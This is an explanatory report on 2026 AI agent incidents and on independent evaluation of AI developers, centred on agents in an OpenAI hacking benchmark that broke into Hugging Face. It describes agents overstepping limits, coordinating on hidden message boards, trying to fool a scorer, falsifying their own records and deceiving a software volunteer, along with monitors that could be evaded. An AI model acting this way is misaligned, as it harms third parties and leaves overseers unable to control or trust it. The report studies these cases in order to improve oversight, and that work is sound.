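AISI had a similar failure in its own tests. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents it was testing took actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people online and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* says its investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

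AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of those runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the 19 were part of a single sustained effort by one agent.

AISI had deliberately left the internet on so that the agents could download tools, so they had not escaped from a sealed environment. It had also switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full capabilities. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. According to OpenAI (2026), the instructions listed the networks that the agents were allowed to attack and some that they were not, but included no rules for using the open internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going out of bounds.

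AISI acknowledges that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. According to its list of its work, AISI had published a post on 21 July reporting that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, so it had some warning. It had no monitoring designed to watch these tests as they ran. A general security alert revealed the problem on the third day after it began, and AISI stopped the tests within about an hour. It has since changed its security, and it planned to have METR review the incident.

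Irregular, a private firm that tests models for OpenAI and other developers, made a different mistake. A configuration error gave its tests internet access they should not have had. The fictional target in one exercise had the same name as a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into the real one. Irregular reported related incidents involving other developers' models in the same environment.

An evaluator's errors can also distort its findings. In December 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run. Along with this result, AISI disclosed that a faulty router setting had let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The models still did difficult work, but the exercise was easier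 than AISI had intended.

### How the incidents became public

Anthropic and AISI announced their incidents themselves. AISI did so a week after the alert and a day after telling OpenAI. OpenAI published Irregular's case on the same day as AISI's announcement, six days after Irregular reported it.

Other incidents came out through the press. OpenAI chose not to disclose that its agents had taken over a German-language wiki until Reuters reported it, according to CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*. Google confirmed an incident after a press report, and Meta attributed another to a testing partner.

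A company that announces its own failures can look worse than one that keeps quiet. Anthropic found three of its four incidents in a large voluntary search, and it published all four. A company that reports no incidents may have tested more safely, searched less thoroughly or decided not to publish, and outsiders can't tell which.

### Why these cases give no detection rate

It would be useful to know what share of serious faults developers find. Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

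Suppose a developer finds 20 faults in a model, an outsider finds 10, and 5 faults are on both lists. The developer found half of the faults the outsider found, so it probably found about half of all the faults, which gives a total of about 40. The two lists contain 25 different faults, so about 15 remain undiscovered.

The method works only if both parties look for the same kinds of fault, search independently and publish everything they find. OpenAI's decoys and AISI's simulated internet tested different situations. If an attack occurred only in AISI's test, OpenAI may never have created the conditions in which the fault appears, which is different from failing to detect it.

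The searches weren't independent either. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review, and AISI based its test of Astra on earlier incidents. In the invented example, suppose the developer gives the outsider some hints, and the number of shared faults rises from five to eight. The estimated total falls to 25 (20 × 10 ÷ 8), of which the two lists already contain 22. Only three faults would seem to remain unfound, although the model hasn't changed.

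Even runs within one test can affect each other. At AISI, Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, and Sol did so in one of 35. One Mythos agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them. Sol's one case came when it reused a credential that a Mythos agent had left in public. If the first agent had left nothing behind, both figures might have been lower.

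Nobody outside the companies knows how many failures remain unpublished, and the companies may not know either. Anthropic had the records of its January breach for seven months before anyone there realised what they contained.

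## The investigation of OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI also had evidence of a serious failure before its staff understood it. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, hundreds of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI took another week to connect the attack with its own tests, and then invited three outside researchers to study how the agents had behaved. Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation of the breach. Unlike an accident board, the researchers could see only what OpenAI agreed to show them.

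### How OpenAI found its own agents

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. Each requires a model to use a specified weakness to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block harmful hacking. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they could all reach an internal store of software packages, which they used to leave each other messages and to get onto the internet.

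OpenAI gives these dates in its technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training start leaving messages in the package store, and an internal team notices some of this |
| 27 June | Staff trace an alert to an ExploitGym run that is using the store as a message board, and on-call responders advise that they needn't stop it |
| 5–7 July | The store has broken down, and staff find that agents had taken control of it; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes testing |
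| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected its data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. When OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, they contacted the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in.

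OpenAI initially said that the models had acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) later described signals that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

### Seven questions and six days

On 29 July OpenAI agreed terms for the investigation with METR and Redwood Research. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, according to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026). OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later.

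The two sides agreed on seven questions:

- Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend to release any of them?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did the agents do, and in what order?
- How did they reason about it?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did ExploitGym itself contribute to the behaviour?

The first six questions resemble ones that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the last question, which might have drawn attention away from its own decisions but turned out to be useful. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its tasks cannot be solved through the specified weakness. METR and Redwood found that impossible tasks led agents to search widely for ways to cheat. OpenAI separately found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents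 discussed on the message board.

METR took no fee, but OpenAI provided free use of its models for the analysis, which the investigators valued at about $400,000. That amount alone is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimated for an entire audit at their lowest level of assurance.

### How the evidence grew

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and written reasoning. By the end they had about 1,300, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

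| Visit | Evidence available | What the investigators thought of it |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts and part of the message board, then about 200 more transcripts and the rest of the board | They didn't know enough about how OpenAI had assembled the data to draw confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, with more time to study them | The transcripts covered only a minority of the activity in the attack |
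| 15–16 August | About 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had | The set covered the vast majority of the activity |

The investigators measured the gap by picking 100 messages at random and trying to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. After the second visit, 15 of the 100 messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise with roughly 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them.

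After the third visit, the investigators checked a new random sample of 100 messages and did much better than before. They found the exact action behind 93 of the messages and identified a likely author for six more. Because they could not attribute only one of the 100, they could be 95% confident that agents missing from their set had written less than about 5% of all the messages.

OpenAI did not supply the larger set of data when first asked. On 3 August the investigators proposed a wider search, but offered to continue without it if they could describe what was missing. OpenAI chose the second option because collecting everything would have taken much longer. It supplied a broader set only after the investigators noted the gap in their second report. They couldn't compel OpenAI to provide the data, but the prospect of a published report with a large gap in its evidence may have helped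 persuade it.

The extra data changed the findings. On their third visit, the investigators learned that some agents had falsified parts of their records, which the first scan for deception had not detected. They also discovered that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a project stage, was part of an agent's name. One agent with that name had given hundreds of assignments to others. If the inquiry had ended after the planned two days, its account of who organised the cheating would have been wrong.

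### Where the two reports differ

METR and Redwood published their findings on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its report. OpenAI had used their work in preparing the report, but METR and Redwood had not seen it before publication and had not agreed to check its claims.

| | METR and Redwood | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack | Agents ran commands on 41 "workers" in Hugging Face's live dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories |
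| Motive | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it | To find or steal solutions |
| Reliability of records | Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts | None of the tampering OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see |

The two descriptions of scale are compatible. METR and Redwood counted the participants because the agreed scope excluded the extent of the damage. OpenAI described the damage, which mattered more to Hugging Face.

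The disagreement about motive is more substantial. Within hours of finding one another, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. In their written reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, and most of their effort went into trying to get past that check. METR and Redwood understand that OpenAI never put such a check in place. If so, the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

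METR and Redwood used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest period. The model classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. The main motive was information about the scorer for about 60 agents, and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they often found the two motives hard to separate.

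OpenAI's explanation is therefore partly right, but it leaves out what the investigators considered the main reason for the attack. OpenAI also describes attempts to deceive the scorer, but doesn't present them as the reason the agents broke into Hugging Face. The reason matters for prevention, because better protection of the answers would not have stopped agents that already had them.

The statements about falsified records are harder to reconcile. METR and Redwood found false entries in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. All were small and easy to recognise, but METR and Redwood could not rule out subtler ones. They also guessed that a scorer that checked the agents' methods would have read the same kind of transcript. OpenAI may have been referring to different logs, or its reviewers may not have seen the same cases. OpenAI needs to resolve the discrepancy, since its plan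 to prevent another attack relies heavily on monitoring what agents write and do.

### What the investigators could not examine

The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to fix the problems. It also did not cover the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. By 19 July that attack involved a third model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, though OpenAI says the two models had different final training.

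The alert on 27 June fell within the agreed dates, so the investigators could study what the agents did that day. They could not study why OpenAI's staff had let the test continue, because that subject was excluded. OpenAI disclosed the decision and said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

The end date also made one of the permitted findings less certain. Agents had administrator access to the package store by 19 July, so an agent could have deleted or changed messages before OpenAI copied the message board the next day. METR and Redwood think this is unlikely, but they had no transcripts from those days to check.

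OpenAI called the attack "an outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of events. The investigators were not allowed to examine whether it was part of a wider pattern, but OpenAI's researchers told them that the models involved had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. METR had also documented 44 earlier incidents in which agents from several developers acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The attack may therefore have been unusual in its scale but not in the behaviour behind it.

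The investigators also couldn't run the research model that had powered about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had shut it down, encrypted it and barred its own researchers from using it. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from, for example, giving the model only solvable tasks to see whether it still tried to break out.

In a related experiment, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model used the instructions and supporting software from one of the company's public products. This claim matters to anyone who uses those products, but METR and Redwood had no mandate to test it.

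### Using one of the models to investigate the attack

The three investigators could not have read all the evidence. Many transcripts contained millions of tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. If each of the 1,300 transcripts were a million words long, one person reading full-time would need about 40 years to finish them.

METR and Redwood delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. It made serious mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data for a chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. METR and Redwood also found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying.

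In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a harmless-looking description. Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had Sol review the case again, it suggested that the first account might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, partly because other agents had approved it.

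The investigators didn't catch Sol lying, but they couldn't be sure they would have noticed if it had. A model from another developer could also have read the transcripts, although OpenAI might have been reluctant to let a competitor's system process confidential material.

The investigators could count messages on the board fairly directly, but the figure of 700 attackers came from Sol's classification of the transcripts. They are probably right that hundreds of agents took part, since most of the board's traffic at the height of the attack concerned Hugging Face. The percentages for the agents' motives are less certain.

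### Redaction and the next invitation

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, whereas SecureBio lets developers remove only confidential business information.

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. They could also state at the front of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an acceptable explanation. They reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it in the text.

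Readers have to take their word for this. The private version contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some information about how it had trained and used the main model.

OpenAI's comments went beyond redactions, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response. They acknowledge in a footnote that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies. They also knew that a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They write that these concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

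Gujarat's pollution auditors were under similar pressure. METR had no fee to lose, but OpenAI could decide not to invite it back. The investigators deserve credit for disclosing this pressure, but readers can't tell which passages would have been harsher if someone other than OpenAI had controlled their access.

### The case for voluntary access

OpenAI did not have to allow outside investigators. Goyal and colleagues point out that the incident did not even trigger California's reporting requirements. If the investigators had refused OpenAI's terms, there would probably have been no outside investigation.

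By accepting them, they obtained facts that other outsiders couldn't have found. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face's own forensic analysis identified about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. But Hugging Face could see only what had happened on its systems, not what the agents had written to each other or the reasoning behind their actions.

The transcripts showed that many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a proposal to email a researcher from a hacked account. But ethical objections rarely changed what the agents did. METR and Redwood found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none of them did. This is evidence against relying on some agents in a large group to report the others.

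Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents. METR and Redwood did not print them in full either, but they reported that the instructions clearly told agents to use only the specified weakness. That makes it harder to blame the cheating on an ambiguous task.

METR and Redwood argue that bringing in outsiders early is valuable and that OpenAI set an excellent precedent. They worked alongside OpenAI's own investigation and published six weeks after the attack ended. They also contradicted OpenAI on an important point, which suggests that OpenAI's cooperation did not stop them from reporting unwelcome answers to the questions they were allowed to ask.

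Other companies could follow this precedent while still controlling the scope of the investigation. A developer might let investigators study an agent's behaviour but not the conduct of managers who ignored warnings about it. That would still be better than refusing all access, as long as nobody treated the findings as a full account of the incident.

### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

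In late July, shortly before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR proposed that developers keep systematic records of misbehaviour by their agents and investigate the worst cases in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely. The access METR wanted, as described by The Decoder, was considerably greater than what it received from OpenAI.

| METR's proposal | The inquiry at OpenAI |
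|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | OpenAI had withdrawn the main model |
| Read complete transcripts or reconstruct the incident | OpenAI supplied most of the relevant transcripts for the agreed dates |
| Interview staff | The investigators spoke with nine researchers |
| Find out how training produced the behaviour | Outside the scope |
| Judge whether the developer's fixes address the cause | Outside the scope |
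| Allow weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

METR also recognised that a narrower initial investigation could establish basic facts sooner. The inquiry at OpenAI fits that description well, but it can't replace the longer investigation.

For now, the main account of the root cause comes from OpenAI. Its researchers reviewed past training and found that it had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Serious unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply during one of the training runs that produced the main model.

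This explanation is plausible, and it reflects badly enough on OpenAI's training that the company had little reason to invent it. But an increase in the behaviour during training doesn't show which exercises caused it. METR suggested removing selected parts of the training data and training again to see whether the behaviour changes. An outsider would need a lot of help from the developer to do that, including computing power.

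### METR and Anthropic's incidents

When Anthropic disclosed Claude's first three break-ins on 30 July, it said it was discussing a review in which METR would have access to all the transcripts and could run the relevant models.

On 5 November, after an 11-week investigation, METR published a report on how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes this report as separate from METR's work on the hacking incidents.

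Running the models would let METR test Anthropic's interpretation of the incidents. Anthropic considers them closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because Claude was wrongly told in its instructions that it had no internet access. But the three models behaved differently from one another when they found signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised a real company's system in all four of its runs and kept attacking. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real but convinced itself otherwise, and a newer internal model stopped its attack.

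Anthropic finds the newest model's behaviour somewhat encouraging but cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. METR could run one by giving all three models the same exercise in a sealed copy of the internet, with accurate instructions in half the runs and Anthropic's original, mistaken instructions in the other half. If Opus 4.7 attacked equally often in both halves, the mistaken instructions would not explain its behaviour.

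## Evaluators inside the companies

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Embedded evaluators can see far more than those who test a model from outside, but they need the company's permission to be there. METR and Redwood arrived at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. Earlier in 2026, METR had tried to assess the risk from four companies' internal AI agents before a disaster happened. By October, six of its staff had desks at Anthropic.

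### Four companies in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report on all four.

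METR assessed companies because a model can cause harm internally before its release, and possibly before conventional pre-release testing has begun. It studied the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without any human's knowledge or approval. METR asked whether the companies' agents could start one, whether they might try, and whether safeguards would stop them. It concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the agents plausibly could have started a small one, but couldn't have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months, and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

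Some of the evidence about motive came from real misbehaviour. The report covers 44 incidents, according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* in the newsletter secureainow. METR collected them from public documents such as system cards, from private disclosures by the companies and from cheating in its own tests. It rated each incident by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its task and how much the agent had done to hide this. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

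The 44 incidents don't show how often agents misbehave, because they weren't drawn from a known number of tasks. A company that searches its logs carefully and reports what it finds to METR will also contribute more incidents than one that doesn't look.

Some of the evidence required an evaluator inside the company. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic testing the systems that monitor its agents for severe misbehaviour, and found several new weaknesses. The researcher could disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attempts almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, so METR thinks current models would find it very hard to do the same.

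### Leaving without telling anyone

Under some earlier agreements, METR had to submit its evaluation reports to companies for approval. This time no company could veto the public report. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

The companies could still redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR disclosed a redaction only if it judged the removed material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that companies removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it did not disclose those redactions.

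A company could also withdraw silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information. METR wrote the private reports before asking for that approval, so a company could have read METR's assessment of it and then withdrawn.

In a hypothetical example, five companies join a similar project and the evaluator finds that two of them monitor their agents badly. One of the two then withdraws, so the public report shows poor monitoring at one of four companies (25%) instead of two of five (40%). A sceptical reader could normally count a company's silence against it, but doesn't know that the fifth company took part. There is no evidence that any company left METR's pilot, although the terms would have kept a departure secret.

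METR offered the silent exit partly to keep good working relationships with the companies, on which its work depends. It says these relationships also influenced smaller decisions, such as setting a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

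Leaving out a weak claim is good practice if the evaluator holds flattering claims to the same standard. Readers lose more when the evaluator avoids comparing companies, because a customer or legislator may want to know which company monitors its agents worst. METR stands by its conclusions, but says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

### Accenture's two jobs

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, quickly endorsed the idea. Six days later Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture.

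Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators could watch models develop during training, follow release decisions and speak directly to staff. They could then check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic would also fund Accenture's work directly, although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

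Accenture also makes money by helping other companies use Anthropic's products. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture in December 2025, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* reports that Accenture launched a security product powered by Claude in March 2026. Accenture had also forecast that its work with key AI partners, including Anthropic and OpenAI, would more than double in the coming year.

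On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter about embedded evaluators. They wanted evaluators to meet at least three conditions:

- no AI developer should own or govern them
- they should have no other significant commercial business with the developers
- no payment or other reward should depend on their findings

Accenture's joint business group seems to conflict with the second condition. Even a fixed fee for the evaluation wouldn't remove the conflict. Suppose a firm earns $10 million from evaluating a developer and $200 million from selling services built on the developer's products. If a critical report creates a 10% chance of losing the services business, its expected cost is $20 million, twice the evaluation revenue. Arthur Andersen's consulting work for Enron raised a similar concern.

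Accenture has relevant experience because it sees how businesses use AI. Losing one evaluation contract may also hurt it less than it would hurt a small nonprofit. But Accenture still has an interest in Claude's commercial success.

### A one-page accord

On 29 September, Trump and leading AI executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. One of the accord's four safety measures encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" (CNBC, 2026).

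The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". It is one page long and doesn't specify how the evaluations should work, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*. A company could plausibly claim to have kept its commitment by hiring an outside firm to run tests the company chose. The accord may still make it harder for a company to refuse outside evaluation, and OpenAI later cited the accord when it named its assessors.

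### The dispute over publication

Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish.

The companies worried that embedded evaluators might take trade secrets to competitors. One measure under discussion was to have company employees observe the evaluators as they worked. Another was to stop an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This second measure could protect secrets, but in such a small field it would also leave fewer evaluators available and make it harder for anyone to compare companies.

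Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over full reports. It said it usually redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

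A company's right to redact a report can be almost the same as a right to approve it if the company defines what is confidential. Reuters saw an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. A developer with that power might accept a report's conclusion but remove the evidence that would persuade readers.

By 8 October, Anthropic had become more open in its talks with some evaluators, according to one of Reuters' sources. On 14 October, METR proposed its own conditions, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. By then, more than 200 researchers had signed the public letter, which also asks for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

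### Six METR staff at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. Reuters reported that six METR employees received company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed.

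The agreement belongs to a system of three tiers that Anthropic is developing.

| Tier | Access | Approval to publish | Redaction | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information for a narrow investigation | Required | Anthropic can refuse to approve the report | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information than in tier 1 | Not required | Allowed, but the evaluator can object publicly | None named |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Not required | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

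According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR is the only evaluator in the top tier so far. Faculty, which Anthropic had introduced as its first embedded evaluator, was therefore not in that tier when Anthropic announced the tier system. Anthropic said its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

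SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio usually lets developers remove only confidential business information, but in the first tier Anthropic has to approve the whole review. Some caution is reasonable when a report deals with weapons. However, Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review, so SecureBio has a reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic, as Gujarat's auditors did when they wanted repeat business. Anthropic could reduce this pressure by publishing its criteria for that decision in advance.

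METR has much more freedom than it did weeks earlier. In September it tested Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the published summary, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR approved the final text. The test covered the model's ability to speed up AI research, and METR said it had not assessed alignment.

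### What Anthropic won't share

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds some information from the public because it could help people with malicious aims, and other information, such as training methods and computing power, because it is a trade secret. Anthropic also withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models (how they are built) from METR. It worries that the architecture could leak because METR's evaluators may also work for other companies.

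To guard against leaks, METR prevents staff who work with Anthropic on other projects from seeing the embedded team's work. But the restriction on architectural information could affect a safety assessment. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR concluded that monitors could probably detect misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. It based this partly on architectural information, which established that the companies' most capable models couldn't carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down.

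If a developer changed the architecture so that a model could reason at length without writing its reasoning down, the monitors could miss its plans. An evaluator who couldn't examine the architecture might not know that the earlier conclusion no longer held. Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share such details after an internal review if the need is serious enough. This exception is sensible, but Anthropic still decides when METR needs the information.

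Alternatively, METR could ask a narrow question, such as how many steps a model can reason through before it has to write something down. A specialist who worked for neither organization could inspect the design and give METR only the answer. Anthropic could then keep most of the architecture secret without being the only judge of whether METR had enough evidence.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

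Embedded evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who study alignment risks. At OpenAI, a dispute over contact with evaluators may have discouraged employees from sharing information.

CNBC reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three employees. The company said they had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

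OpenAI disputed that characterisation. It said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

The two explanations could overlap, since an employee who gave an evaluator restricted information might have broken company policy. CNBC didn't specify what information was involved, so its report doesn't establish whether the dismissals were justified. Either way, employees might become more cautious, especially if they aren't sure what they may tell an evaluator. A written list of subjects they may discuss with evaluators, with a guarantee against retaliation, would help both staff and the company.

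### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, they may receive versions of models saved during training, source code, training data and access to monitoring systems. OpenAI also said they could speak to the researchers and engineers responsible. But each organisation has a different task, and some terms are restrictive.

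| Assessor | Task | Known limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can speak to |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
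| Goodfire | Study the inside of models during training and help fix faults | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Goodfire will publish what it finds, but part of its job is to help OpenAI improve its models. This may be useful, though an assessor who helps fix a model could later find it harder to criticise that model.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is the clearest example of both the gains and the limits of working inside a company. Apollo had only three days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release. Under the agreement, a team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. They will examine whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it.

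OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, also quotes a rule that Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

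Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored an alert. Apollo could publish this if it found the alert and the manager's reply in OpenAI's records. If the manager had responded only in conversation, OpenAI could refuse to confirm the engineer's account. Apollo could then disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but couldn't publish the account. The rule guards against errors and rumours, but it also gives OpenAI influence over testimony about its own conduct.

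Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes a similar criticism and also objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual members of the research teams. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it has its own conflict of interest. But OpenAI itself acknowledged in a footnote that METR's scope would be narrower than METR had proposed.

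OpenAI has also allowed deeper access for particular projects. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's systems for monitoring its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, and METR published the results in October.

### Money and the power to end access

METR is less exposed than Accenture to financial pressure from developers. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no fees for its risk assessments, though companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give it access and free use of their models. In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The figures aren't directly comparable because commitments may cover several years, but METR doesn't need a fee from Anthropic to survive.

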